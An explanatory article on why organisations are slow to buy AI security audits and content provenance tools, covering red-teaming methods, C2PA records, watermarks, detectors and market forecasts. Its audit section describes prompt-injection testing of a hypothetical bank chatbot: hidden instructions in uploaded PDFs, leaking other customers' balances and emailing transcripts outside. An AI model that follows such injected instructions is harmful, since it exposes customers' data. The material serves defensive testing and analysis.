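# Why buyers are slow to adopt AI security audits and content provenance tools

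## What are AI security audits and provenance tools, and who buys them?

AI assurance means measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system is trustworthy. One form of it is the AI security audit, which assesses how someone could attack an AI system, make it leak data or make it misbehave. Content provenance tools belong to a related field. They record or detect where a photograph, video, audio recording or document came from and what people or software did to it afterwards. Both have older counterparts in the penetration tests that companies buy for their websites and networks, and the metadata that cameras and picture agencies store in image files.

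In the trade, a provider makes an AI system and puts it on the market, and a deployer uses the system in its own work. A bank that runs a customer-service chatbot on another company's language model is a deployer.

### What an AI security audit delivers

Suppose the bank's chatbot answers questions about accounts, reads documents that customers upload and can send emails. Ordinary penetration testing covers the servers and code around the chatbot, but not prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the chatbot reads so that it follows them. A language model receives its owner's instructions and a stranger's text as one stream of words, so the attack can work even if the surrounding code has no bugs.

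An auditor needs to know which AI systems there are to test. *AI Red Teaming*, from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free guidance on software security, advises organisations to begin with an inventory that lists every AI system in operation, its level of risk and a named owner. For banks, this is also becoming a regulatory matter. Singapore's financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, no longer treats an AI inventory as optional, according to QA Financial's *MAS sets global AI testing benchmark*.

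If the bank runs a downloaded model on its own machines, the auditor can also scan the model files before anyone loads them. Some file formats can carry code that runs when a computer loads the model, and the scanner searches for such code. The scan doesn't test how the model will respond to a hostile customer.

The bank needs red teaming for that. Red teaming means testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would, and much of it is automated. *AI Red-Teaming Design*, a review of 23 red-teaming resources by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, places the tools on a range between two designs. Benchmark-style tools such as NVIDIA's Garak send a fixed set of attack prompts and calculate the share that work, called the attack success rate. Harnesses such as Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute, provide the software for running tests, and testers add their own attacks and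 code. Human red teamers take longer but can change their approach mid-conversation, which matters because a safeguard that works on the first turn may fail by the tenth.

OWASP's *AI security testing* describes a procedure for testing prompt injection. A test of the bank's chatbot would go roughly like this. The tester collects known attacks and adapts them to goals such as obtaining another customer's balance, extracting a promise of a mortgage rate, or having the chatbot email a transcript to an outside address. The tester pairs each attack with a check, such as searching the reply for a dummy customer's account number. Because the chatbot reads uploads, the tester also hides instructions inside a PDF and submits it the way a customer would. Software then varies the wording, encoding and formatting of the attacks. The tester runs each attack several times, since the same model can block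 a request once and grant it the next time, and uses the same filters that the bank uses in production.

The AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes a similar exercise in Singapore in 2025. The foundation, a subsidiary of the country's infocomm regulator, matched 17 organisations that deployed generative AI, including the banks Standard Chartered and UOB, with 16 specialist testing firms. The rules called for a third-party audit, meaning that the auditor had to be independent of both the system's developer and its user. Many of the tests took 50 to 100 hours of combined effort over two to four weeks. The foundation's *Fourtitude.ai x AIDX* (2025) documents a case close to the bank's, in which the testing firm AIDX used ten attack methods to look for culturally and religiously offensive answers from a Malaysian customer-service chatbot. AIDX scored the replies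 automatically and sent only the high-risk, low-scoring ones to human experts. It did not test for data theft, but Techgoondu's *Singapore expands AI assurance pilot to test AI agents, prompt injections* (2025) reports that the regulator added data leakage and prompt injection to a successor scheme that July.

At the end, the buyer gets a findings report. A useful entry describes the attack, the steps to reproduce it, how often it worked (say 7 times in 50), what it could cost the bank and what to change. In its buyer's guide, *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0*, OWASP asks for human verification of the most serious findings, according to a summary in Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder*. The bank's engineers then fix what they can. A rule in the banking software that releases a balance only to a verified customer would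 be a stronger fix than telling the chatbot never to reveal balances, because an injected instruction can override what the chatbot was told. A retest repeats the successful attacks against the repaired system.

A successful attack proves that a system has a hole, but a failed one does much less to show that it has none. If each prompt independently has a one-in-10,000 chance of triggering a failure, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* prompts is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ, so 99.99% confidence takes about 92,000 prompts. Sellers sometimes understate this number. Safeer Mohiuddin, co-founder of the testing firm Guardrails AI, put it at about 10,000 in the AI Verify Foundation report, but that many prompts would give only a 63% chance of seeing the failure. Most testers in the Singapore pilot used a few hundred test cases. Three hundred would very probably expose a weakness that shows up once in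 a hundred attempts, but would miss the one-in-10,000 failure 97% of the time.

An audit covers one combination of model, instructions, tools and filters. A new model version can make its results out of date, so OWASP recommends running the tests regularly. Continuous monitoring software is a separate product that watches the live system and raises an alert when its behaviour changes or an attack seems to be under way. Blocking software, often sold as "guardrails", sits between the customer and the model and stops inputs or outputs that it classifies as dangerous. It is the only one of these products that stops an attack by itself. The audit tests how well the blocking software and the rest of the bank's system withstand attacks.

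### How a provenance record works

The main technical standard for provenance comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose steering committee includes Adobe, the BBC, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Sony. The coalition calls its signed records Content Credentials. C2PA's *Content Credentials* specification uses a photograph as its worked example. A similar case would be a news photograph of a flooded street, taken with a camera that supports the standard.

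1. The camera computes a cryptographic hash of the image, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters a single pixel. Nobody can in practice construct a different image with the same hash.
2. It writes a set of statements about the file, such as the camera model, the time and perhaps the place. C2PA requires a statement of how the file began, with a specific code for media that a generative AI model produced.
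3. It bundles the statements and the hash together and signs the bundle with a private key. A certificate ties the matching public key to the signer. The camera then embeds the finished record in the image file.
4. The photographer crops the picture in editing software that also supports the standard. The software adds a new signed record with a new hash, notes the crop and keeps the camera's record as part of the history.
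5. The newspaper adds its name. The signatures so far identify tools, not people or companies, so the publisher signs a separate identity statement with its own certificate.

IPTC (2026), the news industry's technical standards body, currently recommends a variation on the last step. It advises newsrooms to remove all earlier records at publication and attach a new one containing only what the publisher will vouch for, because camera records can contain a location that endangers a source and few tools can yet redact individual items. Readers must then rely on the publisher's account of the photograph, since the camera's record is no longer attached.

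When the photograph reaches a social media platform, the platform's software can check it. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a report from Microsoft, which co-founded C2PA, describe the validation: find the signed record, confirm that the signature is good and that the signer's certificate is on a list of trusted ones, then recompute the hash of the image and compare it with the hash in the record. On LinkedIn, an image that passes carries a small "cr" icon, and a click on it brings up the tool and the certificate's owner. (The copy that LinkedIn displays has lost the record itself, as IPTC points out.)

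A valid record shows who signed the file and that the file has not changed since. It does not show that the street flooded, because the photographer may have staged the scene or the newspaper may have put today's date on last year's flood. C2PA itself states that provenance alone cannot establish whether content is true. The recorded origin can also be false if someone misuses a key. Young and colleagues describe an attacker who takes a screen capture of an AI-generated picture and signs it as a camera photograph with a stolen certificate. They also describe the reverse, in which someone makes a trivial AI edit to a genuine photograph, the editing tool correctly records the use of AI, and a platform with a crude display labels the whole picture AI-generated.

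A missing record means even less, because many cameras and programs never write one. C2PA answers "Maybe" when asked whether people should distrust media without Content Credentials.

### Watermarks and detectors

A watermark is embedded in the pixels of an image, while a C2PA record is stored alongside them in the file. To add a watermark, an encoder alters the image or sound too slightly for a person to notice, in a pattern that decoding software can recover. The pattern often holds just an identifier, rather than the history that a C2PA record holds. If a reader takes a screenshot of the flood picture, the new file won't have the C2PA record, but a robust watermark may still be there. Google puts both a C2PA record and its own watermark, SynthID, into images from its Gemini model.

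Watermarks have two drawbacks that signed records do not. Detection is statistical, so decoders sometimes miss a watermark or report one that isn't there. And a watermark built to resist deliberate removal depends on keeping its algorithm secret, because people who know the algorithm can work out how to remove the mark. IPTC concludes that no open standard for durable watermarks is possible.

C2PA records and watermarks work best together. The watermark's identifier can point to a stored copy of the C2PA record, so software can find the record even after someone has stripped it from the file. Young and colleagues examined 60 combinations of results from records, watermarks and fingerprints (codes computed from the content and looked up in a database, with nothing added to the file). They found that only a valid record attached to the file, or a watermark leading to a stored record whose hash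 matches the file, gave high confidence. If someone later crops a photograph, the watermark may survive but the hash will no longer match, so the watermark is a useful lead for an investigator but proves little. The European Union's code of practice for AI-generated content likewise calls for at least two layers of marking where necessary, according to Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026).

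In this market, "detector" can mean software that looks for a known watermark or record, or software that estimates from the content alone whether AI made it. The second kind uses clues such as visual artefacts and inconsistent noise patterns. C2PA software does not look for these, as World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* explains. The great advantage of estimating from content is that it doesn't need the cooperation of whoever made the file, which a forger will not give.

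A detector gives only a probability that an image is AI-generated. If a picture desk receives 10,000 photographs, of which 100 are AI-generated, a detector that is right 95% of the time on both real and generated images will flag 95 of the fakes and 495 of the genuine pictures. About five in six flags will be wrong. Such a detector can help the desk choose which pictures to examine more closely, but it can't establish who took a photograph or when.

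### Who pays and who benefits

*The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021), by the CDEI, a British government advisory body, borrows a scheme from accounting in which an assurance engagement has three parties. A practitioner examines the responsible party's system, and an assurance user relies on the conclusion. In a company audit, the audited company pays and its investors rely on the result. AI security audits often work the same way, while provenance tools have a longer chain of payers.

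| Who pays | What they buy or build | Who else gains |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Red teaming of models; watermarks and records on outputs | Deployers who build on the model; people who come across its outputs |
| Deployers, such as the bank | Audits, monitoring, blocking software | Customers whose data the system could leak |
| Publishers | Certificates and signing software | Readers; people whom a forger using the publisher's name would deceive |
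| Online platforms | Software that reads and displays records; detectors | Users; publishers whose names appear beside their work |
| Governments | Audits of public services; signing of official media | Citizens who use the services or rely on the media |

Each of these buyers gets something for itself. The bank wants to avoid a leak that would lose it money and damage its reputation. A publisher gets some protection against impersonation, and a platform can label AI-generated content automatically instead of guessing. But people outside the contract also benefit. If the bank's auditor finds a weakness in the underlying model and the provider fixes it, every other company using that model is safer, though only the bank paid for the audit. Customers benefit too, although they did not choose the auditor and will probably never see the findings. *Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem*, from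 the non-profit coalition Partnership on AI, argues that well-founded trust has to reach governments and affected communities as well as the organisations that buy and deploy AI. That would require sharing much more information beyond the payer and the auditor.

Governments also decide what some of the other buyers must pay for. Under the European code, providers of AI systems mark their systems' outputs and make them detectable, and deployers label deepfakes and certain published texts, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*.

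Three organizations pay for the flood photograph's provenance record, and the reader who clicks on the icon pays none of them for it. The camera maker pays to build signing into the hardware, the newspaper pays for its certificate and changes to its publishing system, and the platform pays to read the record and design the icon.

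## How slow is uptake, and compared with what?

Companies spend little on securing their AI systems, but the amount is rising quickly. The research firm Gartner (2026) forecast in August that organisations worldwide would spend $2.8 billion on products that secure AI in 2026, 83% more than in 2025, and $4.8 billion in 2027. This spending lags behind companies' use of AI and is far below what some forecasters expected in 2024. But it is growing at least as fast as spending on a successful earlier product, software for securing cloud applications, did when it was at the same level.

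### Fast growth from a small base

Organisations worldwide spent $193 billion on information security, from firewalls to consultants, in 2024, and in July 2025 Gartner (2025) expected them to spend $240 billion in 2026. Gartner has since raised its 2026 estimate to $247.5 billion and forecasts $276.1 billion for 2027, according to Software Strategies Blog's *Only 16% govern third-party AI*, which draws on a Gartner dataset from September 2026. On these estimates, products that secure AI account for about 1.1% of security spending in 2026 and 1.7% in 2027. A bank with a £10 million security budget that matched the 2026 average would spend about £115,000 on them.

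Spending on securing AI grew by 83% in 2026, but it added only $1.3 billion because the 2025 base was about $1.5 billion. Information security spending grew by 13.6% in the same year and added nearly $30 billion to a base of about $218 billion. Securing AI accounted for about 4% of the new security spending.

If both growth rates held, the share would pass 10% in under five years, but Gartner doesn't expect them to hold. It forecasts growth of 69% in 2027 and roughly 60% in 2028, and the September dataset projects a $16 billion market in 2030, a little over 4% of all security spending.

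The number of AI systems that need protection is growing too. If a company doubled the number it ran and raised its spending on securing them by 83%, it would spend less on each one than before. Gartner surveys reported by Software Strategies Blog suggest that far more organisations use AI tools than have controls on them. Public generative AI tools are in production at 86% of organisations, but only 16% enforce rules on how employees use outside AI applications, and only 22% include AI models when they scan their software repositories for compromised components. The blog gives no sample sizes for these three figures, and they may come from different surveys, so they are only a rough guide.

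Spending totals also miss some of what organisations do. Gartner describes its category as software and platforms, so human red teams probably fall outside it. A bank whose own engineers run Garak or Inspect, both free to download, adds nothing to the total either. Some suppliers also build AI protections into products that customers already have. Gartner expects large vendors to do this with AI governance platforms and AI gateways, which control the traffic between a company's software and the models it uses. Even if true spending were three times Gartner's figure, it would still be only about 3.4% of the security total.

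Spending is an even worse measure of uptake for provenance tools. C2PA is an open standard, and manufacturers build signing into cameras and editing software that people buy for other reasons. The share of published images that carry a provenance record is a better measure than revenue.

### The British estimates

The British government's main estimate of the AI assurance industry is now two years old. *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), counted 524 firms supplying AI assurance in the UK, with about 12,600 employees and £1.01 billion in gross value added (the value of what firms produce minus what they buy in to produce it). Only 84 of the firms specialised in assurance, and they accounted for £0.36 billion of the value added. The largest group was 225 AI developers. The count also covers much more than security,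 since AI assurance includes bias audits, governance advice and training.

DSIT put the gap between suppliers' current turnover and what buyers might spend at £1.08 billion to £5.05 billion. The top of that range is nearly five times the bottom, and DSIT's main text doesn't give the assumptions behind it. Turnover is fairly easy to estimate from company accounts, so most of the uncertainty must come from the estimate of possible spending.

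In *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market*, Frontier Economics, the consultancy that did the economic analysis, uses interviews and economic theory to explain why it expected a shortfall. Interviewees thought that both supply and demand were below their potential. Theory predicts the same in a market with four problems that Frontier identified: buyers and sellers have unequal information, some benefits go to people who don't pay, the future of the AI market is uncertain, and firms fail to coordinate. The shortfall is therefore an estimate of how much more organisations might buy if the market worked better, which is much weaker evidence than a list of customers who wanted an audit and couldn't get one.

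Part of the gap may come from a lack of suitable suppliers rather than from buyers, since Frontier's interviewees suggested that supply lagged behind possible demand. Adding the gap to the £1.01 billion would not give the size of the potential market, because the gap is based on turnover, while the £1.01 billion is value added, which is smaller.

DSIT projected that the market could reach £6.53 billion by 2035, up from £1.01 billion in 2024, if it kept growing at the rate of the previous five years. That works out at about 18% a year, much slower than Gartner's forecasts for securing AI. DSIT itself compared the market with cyber security assurance, a mature business worth nearly £4 billion to the UK economy.

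In January 2026, a report from Imperial College London still cited Frontier's study, which it dated to May 2024. The government's newer research covers a narrower market, firms that protect AI systems from attack. DSIT's *AI and Software Cyber Security Market Analysis*, from early 2025, found 66 such firms active in the UK, 14 of them specialists. A year later, Ipsos and Perspective Economics' *Cyber Security Sectoral Analysis Report 2026* found 111, 32 of them specialists.

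| UK firms selling cyber security for AI | 2025 study | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| All firms | 66 | 111 |
| Specialists | 14 | 32 |
| Specialists' estimated revenue | £68.6 million | £69.4 million |
| Specialists' staff (full-time equivalent) | 277 | 417 |

The number of specialists more than doubled, but their combined revenue rose by only about 1%, so average revenue per specialist fell from £4.9 million to £2.2 million. Together, the 32 specialists earned less than half a percent of the UK cyber security sector's £14.7 billion revenue.

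By these figures, the number of sellers is growing much faster than customer spending, but slow adoption is only one possible explanation. One large firm dropping off the list could hide growth among the rest, and a start-up founded last year may have staff and investors but few sales. Many small firms also don't have to publish their revenue. The other 79 firms on the 2026 list include much larger companies, and Ipsos and Perspective Economics could not separate their AI security work from the rest of their business. They call their estimates indicative. Even so, the revenue estimate shows nothing like 83% growth, and it is better evidence of purchases than a survey of intentions because it draws partly on company accounts.

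### The $276 billion forecast

In July 2024, Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways (2024), in *Assuring growth*, a briefing for the Social Market Foundation, a British think tank, cited a much larger number. The investment firm Juniper Ventures had modelled the global market for "AI assurance technology" and expected it to grow from $1.6 billion in 2023 to $276 billion in 2030. The annual growth rate *g* that this requires comes from

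1.6 × (1 + *g*)⁷ = 276,

which gives *g* ≈ 1.09, or 109% a year. The market would have to more than double every year for seven years.

Had sales grown at a steady rate toward the target of $276 billion in 2030, they would have been $3.3 billion in 2024, $7 billion in 2025 and $14.5 billion in 2026. Gartner's figure for securing AI, $2.8 billion, is about a fifth of the 2026 amount. To reach the target from there, sales would have to more than triple every year. The target is about what Gartner expects the world to spend on all information security in 2027.

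Juniper's category is much wider than Gartner's, so this isn't quite a fair test. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways list five areas: techniques for aligning AI with its developers' goals, security for AI systems and hardware, auditing tools, risk management tools, and digital authentication, which includes marking AI-generated content. They also say the category includes technologies that don't yet exist, and give this as a reason to expect such growth.

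But for the forecast to be on track, the areas that Gartner leaves out would need nearly $12 billion of sales in 2026, and it's hard to see where those sales would come from. AI companies do most alignment work themselves, and much provenance software uses a free standard. Technology that doesn't exist yet has no sales, though it could still produce a late surge. The surge needed to meet the forecast grows with each year that sales fall below the forecast path.

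Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways used the number to argue for public funding. They calculated that if the UK won the same share of this market as it had of global cyber security, about 8.5%, its companies could be earning £18 billion a year by 2030. They asked the government for £50 million in prizes and other payments for results. Four months later, DSIT projected £6.53 billion for 2035. Revenue and value added are different measures, but that does not explain why DSIT's figure is so much lower after five more years of growth.

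Other forecasters are closer to Gartner. Dell'Oro Group's *AI Systems Security Market to Rise from Zero to Nearly $8 B* (2026) describes a market with about 60 vendors and almost no revenue so far. The market research firm MarketsandMarkets expects spending on "AI trust, risk and security management" to grow 30% a year, from $3.09 billion in 2026 to $11.61 billion in 2031, as reported in SecurityWorldMarket's *Market for securing AI set to balloon to $11.61 billion by 2031*.

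| Forecaster | What the category covers | 2026 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner, in Software Strategies Blog | Software for securing AI, controlling its use and governing it | $3 billion | $16 billion |
| MarketsandMarkets, in SecurityWorldMarket | AI trust, risk and security management | $3.1 billion | $8.9 billion (from its growth rate) |
| Dell’Oro Group | Protection and testing of AI models, applications and agents | "Essentially zero" at the start of the forecast | Nearly $8 billion |
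| Juniper Ventures, in Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways | Five areas, including technologies not yet invented | $14.5 billion (from its growth rate) | $276 billion |

Dell'Oro's starting point and Gartner's $3 billion probably differ mostly because the two firms define the market differently. Dell'Oro counts tools that protect or test an AI system. Gartner also counts software that controls which AI tools employees may use, and it files almost half of its 2026 total under "other". The three lower forecasts for 2030 differ by a factor of about two at most, but Juniper's is 17 times the highest of them.

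### How earlier security products spread

The closest precedent with figures is the cloud-native application protection platform (CNAPP), which checks a company's cloud software for insecure settings and signs of attack. Dell'Oro put CNAPP sales at nearly $4 billion in 2025, after five years of growth averaging more than 60% a year. That implies sales of less than $400 million in 2020.

CNAPP sales were $2.8 billion in 2024, according to Dell'Oro Group's *CNAPP Market to Expand to Nearly $8 B by 2029* (2025). Gartner gives the same figure for securing AI in 2026. CNAPP sales grew by about 40% the next year, whereas Gartner expects 69% growth for securing AI. AI security has also come sooner after the technology it protects. Amazon began renting out cloud computing in 2006, and 14 years later CNAPP was still a small product, though companies were already buying other kinds of cloud security.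 Securing AI will have reached $2.8 billion about four years after the release of ChatGPT.

Compared with CNAPP, uptake isn't slow. But CNAPP is a flattering comparison for any new product because it succeeded, and analysts seldom publish five-year growth rates for security products that sold poorly. The comparison also mixes two firms' definitions, and Dell'Oro's figure for AI security would make the new market look far less advanced than Gartner's does.

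The CNAPP forecasts also suggest that forecasters don't always overshoot. In May 2025 Dell'Oro Group expected the market to grow by 22% a year to $7.7 billion in 2029. Another year at that rate would bring it to $9.4 billion in 2030. Eight months later, Dell'Oro Group's *CNAPP to Reach $12.9 B by 2030* (2026) gave a 2030 forecast more than a third higher than that.

Breach and attack simulation is a less successful precedent. This software, sold since the mid-2010s, safely imitates known attacks to see whether a company's defences stop them. It resembles automated AI red teaming more closely than CNAPP does, because customers buy it to find weaknesses. After roughly a decade, only 39% of organisations use it or similar simulation tools to confirm that attackers could exploit a weakness, while 61% still rely on traditional penetration testing, according to Gartner figures in Software Strategies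 Blog. If AI red teaming follows the same course, most organisations will still not be using it in the early 2030s.

Some organisations have not bought basic cyber security either. When Ipsos and Perspective Economics interviewed British cyber security firms, one with 50 to 249 employees said, "'Do nothing' is our biggest competition." An interviewee from a firm with fewer than ten employees, who had started out ten years earlier, complained that customers still treated security as nice to have. Both were talking about cyber security in general, so some of the reluctance that AI security vendors meet is not specific to AI.

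### Surveys, plans and purchases

Most evidence about why organisations do or don't buy comes from surveys, and companies that sell AI security pay for many of them. This can bias the results in either direction. A vendor that recruits respondents from its mailing list or at a security conference reaches people who already care about the subject, so it will probably overestimate how many organisations test their AI systems. But the vendor also benefits from finding that most companies are dangerously exposed, and it can produce that result by setting a strict standard for adequate protection. A large sample doesn't correct either bias.

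Governments that survey suppliers have no product to advertise, but their surveys still record sellers' impressions of their customers. For DSIT's *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* (2026), the research company Pye Tait surveyed 50 providers of AI security and 200 providers of software security between November 2025 and January 2026. It asked them to rate, from 1 to 10, how much interest current and potential clients had shown over the past six to 12 months. AI security providers gave average scores of 6.2 to 7.2, depending on the type of service, and software security providers gave 5.8 to 6.2.

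Sellers of AI security saw slightly more interest than sellers of software security, an older and much larger product. But 70% of the AI security sellers said that more client demand would help them expand what they offered, compared with 33% of the software security sellers. Clients can be very interested in a risk such as prompt injection without buying anything. The British specialists' flat revenue fits this explanation, though their accounts may lag behind the survey. Gartner analyst Ruggero Contu similarly observed in the firm's 2025 forecast that established security spending was continuing as normal while some organisations were more cautious about anything new.

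Participation in the survey was voluntary, and DSIT says the sample is not statistically representative. Only 37 AI security providers answered one of the questions about client interest, so a few enthusiastic sellers could move the average.

Survey questions about future plans need even more caution. A security manager who says the company will red-team its chatbot next year may not control the budget, and may have changed jobs by then. A signed contract is much better evidence, and a renewed one is better still, because the customer has already seen what it got for its money.

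Changing how a market is defined can make it appear to grow when it hasn't, or hide real growth. In the Gartner data that Software Strategies Blog reports, products that use AI to do ordinary security work bring in $49 billion in 2026, about 17 times as much as products that secure AI. A figure for the "AI security market" that includes both therefore doesn't measure the market for audits. Companies' descriptions of themselves are also unreliable. In Pye Tait's survey, 71% of software security providers called themselves specialists, but when researchers classified such firms from their websites and other public data, only 9% qualified.

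Counts also differ between publications from the same department. DSIT reported 524 firms in November 2024, but its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* puts the count from the same research at 161 UK-based assurance firms. A reader who took the smaller number for an update would wrongly conclude that about two-thirds of the firms had disappeared.

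## Do buyers know the risks these products address?

Security chiefs at large companies mostly know that AI systems carry risks of their own, and in 2026 many planned to spend more on reducing them. Managers in other departments know much less, and so do many organisations that buy AI ready-made from a supplier. Even a well-informed security chief often can't say which AI systems the company is running.

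A buyer can be unaware of the risk, the product or its own exposure. At the bank with the customer-service chatbot, managers may never have heard of prompt injection. They may have heard of it but not know that anyone sells tests for it. Or they may know both but not realise that the marketing department has connected a second chatbot to the customer database. They can learn about prompt injection from the news and about red teaming from a salesperson, but they will find the second chatbot only by taking an inventory of the bank's own systems.

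### British business leaders in 2024

The best evidence about managers outside security comes from a survey that the British government commissioned. *AI Assurance Taxonomies* (Houghton and King, 2024) reports online questionnaire responses from 1,347 business leaders and managers in seven industries, and 30 longer interviews with leaders in recruitment, finance and automated vehicles.

Almost all the leaders surveyed (98%) were familiar with risk assessment as an AI assurance technique, and 94% were familiar with performance testing and with compliance audits. Only 37% knew of model cards, which are short documents describing what a model is for and how well it works. Red teaming, the main technique in an AI security audit, was the least known, at 35%.

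The 98% figure probably overstates how much respondents knew. Anyone who has filled in a fire risk assessment will recognise the term "risk assessment", and Houghton and King found that respondents favoured terms from established business processes. Few may have known what a risk assessment of a chatbot should contain.

Among leaders whose organisations already used AI, 86% expected to keep using it, but only 44% felt comfortable demonstrating that it complied with British rules. The reasons they gave were a poor understanding of the UK's regulatory approach (52%), of assurance techniques (50%) and of AI assurance in general (48%). However, discomfort is an ambiguous sign of how much leaders know, because a manager who has read the rules may feel less comfortable than one who hasn't.

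Some buyers seem less informed than they are because they use different terms. Just 10% of leaders in financial services used the term "AI assurance", while 30% preferred "AI risk management". One interviewee from a bank called the government's term "too woolly" and said managing AI risks was one small part of what the bank already did. A bank like that may do much of the work without recognising the term suppliers use for it.

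DSIT concluded from the same programme of research that firms deploying AI had limited awareness of the risks, and that most users of assurance wanted to protect their reputation. The risks interviewees raised also varied by industry. Those from automated vehicles talked about safety, while those in finance and recruitment talked about bias and fairness. A lender that takes AI risk seriously could therefore pay for a bias audit but leave its chatbot open to attack.

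The survey is now two and a half years old, and more managers have probably heard of red teaming since then. It is still more useful here than the newer surveys of security staff, because the people who approve purchases often work in other departments.

### Differences between industries

CDEI's *Industry temperature check* (2022), a British study, suggests that gaps in knowledge vary by industry. It draws on ministerial roundtables, a symposium, interviews and an online survey. Survey respondents picked the three most pressing barriers to AI assurance in their sector, and CDEI ranked the results.

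| Barrier | Recruitment | Finance | Automated vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of knowledge or skills | High | High | High |
| Not knowing which assurance techniques exist | Medium | High | Low |
| Lack of demand | High | Medium | High |
| Uncertain regulation | Not identified | High | Low |
| No way to gain recognition for assurance work | Not identified | Low | High |

Vehicle makers already test for safety, so they largely knew which techniques existed. They wanted a certificate or quality mark to show customers that they had done the work. Financial firms had experienced auditors and a dedicated regulator but didn't know how to adapt their existing checks to AI. Recruitment firms mostly bought AI tools from other companies and often assumed that the supplier had already checked them. Many didn't know that they might have to monitor the tools themselves.

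Only 41 people answered the online survey, fewer than 14 per sector on average, so one or two different answers could have changed a ranking. The explanations from the interviews are more informative than the rankings.

People who don't know that a product exists may also say in surveys that nobody offers it, so poor awareness can look like poor supply. Respondents from the vehicle industry gave high priority to the complaint that relevant standards were not available. CDEI pointed out that many were, and cited a database of more than 175 published standards for automated driving.

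### Security chiefs in 2026

Specialists are much better informed. ETR (2026), a research firm that sells to technology companies and investors, surveyed 517 technology leaders who focus on security and published the results in March. For the first time in ETR's annual survey, protection for language models and generative AI ranked first for planned budget growth, ahead of cloud security, with about 59% planning to spend more on it.

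Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) reports similar concern among more than 1,500 security leaders and practitioners in 14 countries. Darktrace sells security software that uses AI. In its survey, 92% were concerned about what AI agents (systems that take actions by themselves) meant for security, but that total includes people who were only slightly concerned. For outside language models such as ChatGPT, 44% were very or extremely concerned.

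Pentera (2026), which sells automated security testing, concluded that awareness was no longer the main difficulty. It had paid the research firm Global Surveyz to run a December 2025 survey of 300 senior IT and security executives at American companies with at least 3,000 employees. Half the executives named a lack of in-house expertise among their two biggest barriers to securing AI, and 48% named poor visibility of how their company used it.

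Two-thirds of the executives had limited or no visibility of their AI systems, which is also a form of ignorance. The other third had good visibility but still thought it likely that employees were using AI without approval, and nobody claimed to know about every system. Limited visibility was more common at companies with fewer than 5,000 employees (78%) than at those with 10,000 or more (57%).

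Knowing about the risk did not make it a top concern for the executives. When they chose the three targets that worried them most, no more than a fifth included their AI systems. Identity controls, cloud infrastructure, websites and programming interfaces all ranked higher. Their ranking may be reasonable, since attackers who got into these companies had mostly come through websites and employees' devices.

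Most of this evidence shows that concern is high, not that it has risen. ETR's ranking and HiddenLayer (2026) do make comparisons with earlier years. In the survey by HiddenLayer, which sells software that protects AI models, the share of organisations that saw unapproved AI use as a definite or probable problem rose from 61% in 2025 to 76% in 2026. The company's press release gives the sample as 250 IT and security leaders, but the page for the full report, HiddenLayer's *AI Threat Landscape 2026* (2026), mentions more than 500 security professionals.

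### From concern to purchases

In Pentera's survey, only 11% of companies had tools made specifically to protect AI systems, while 64% were evaluating some. Just 1% had a separate budget for AI security. Another 78% paid for it out of broader security budgets, and the remaining 21% expected to create a separate budget within a year.

In Pentera's survey, 52% of the executives said penetration testers targeted their company's AI systems. Only 4% of the companies had not yet added any AI-related scenario to their attack exercises, but the scenarios Pentera listed included phishing emails written by AI, which test employees rather than an AI system.

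ETR reports that 54% of organisations were "already spending or planning to invest" in AI-related security tools within six months, but this figure doesn't separate current spending from plans. Its results on controls already in use are more informative. Only 3% of organisations had deployed controls designed for AI agents broadly across their live systems, and 20% had none.

The gap has lasted for several years. According to BetaNews' *77 percent of companies have seen breaches in their AI*, 94% of the IT leaders in HiddenLayer's first survey had set aside money to secure AI in 2024, but 92% were still working on a comprehensive plan. In the next survey, 96% were increasing their AI security budgets for 2025. In the 2026 survey, 91% had added AI security budgets for 2025, but more than 40% of organisations had given AI security less than 10% of their budget.

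Those answers don't fit the sales figures. Suppose that half of the world's security spending in 2025 came from companies that gave AI security at least a tenth of their security budget. They alone would have spent about $11 billion on it, seven times Gartner's estimate of $1.5 billion for the whole market. Gartner counts only software, so staff time could explain part of the difference. Respondents may also have counted security products that use AI, or ordinary tools that happen to protect AI systems. Nine out of ten companies in the survey say they have a budget, but that is very little evidence of who has bought an audit.

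Limited budgets may be holding some buyers back. ISG's *Cybersecurity Study 2026* (2026) found that 58% of respondents considered their security budgets insufficient for AI-related risks, whereas only 17% of Pentera's executives named budget as a main barrier. The two results are compatible because Pentera allowed only two answers, so an executive who chose lack of staff and lack of visibility could not also choose budget.

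Concern has led to some purchases and many more plans. Darktrace advertises its findings as evidence of a "widening gap between awareness and action".

### Why companies learn slowly from incidents

A bank could learn about AI risks from what happens to other banks, but many victims keep quiet. In the survey of 250 IT leaders reported in HiddenLayer (2024), 45% of organisations had chosen not to report an AI-related breach because they feared damage to their reputation. The figure in the 2026 survey was 53%, even though 85% of respondents supported mandatory disclosure. The earlier press release is dated March 2024 but must come from 2025, because it counts breaches for all of 2024.

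HiddenLayer benefits when breaches look common, so its counts deserve some suspicion. It reported that 74% of organisations definitely knew of an AI breach in 2024, a high figure for a type of attack that rarely makes the news. Respondents' admission of not disclosing breaches is more believable, since they had no obvious reason to invent it.

Many companies can't tell whether they have had an AI breach. In HiddenLayer's 2026 survey, 31% did not know whether they had had one in the previous year. If a chatbot reveals a customer's balance, the log may show an ordinary request from an authorised system. Investigators who find a stolen password may stop there without checking what an AI tool did with it.

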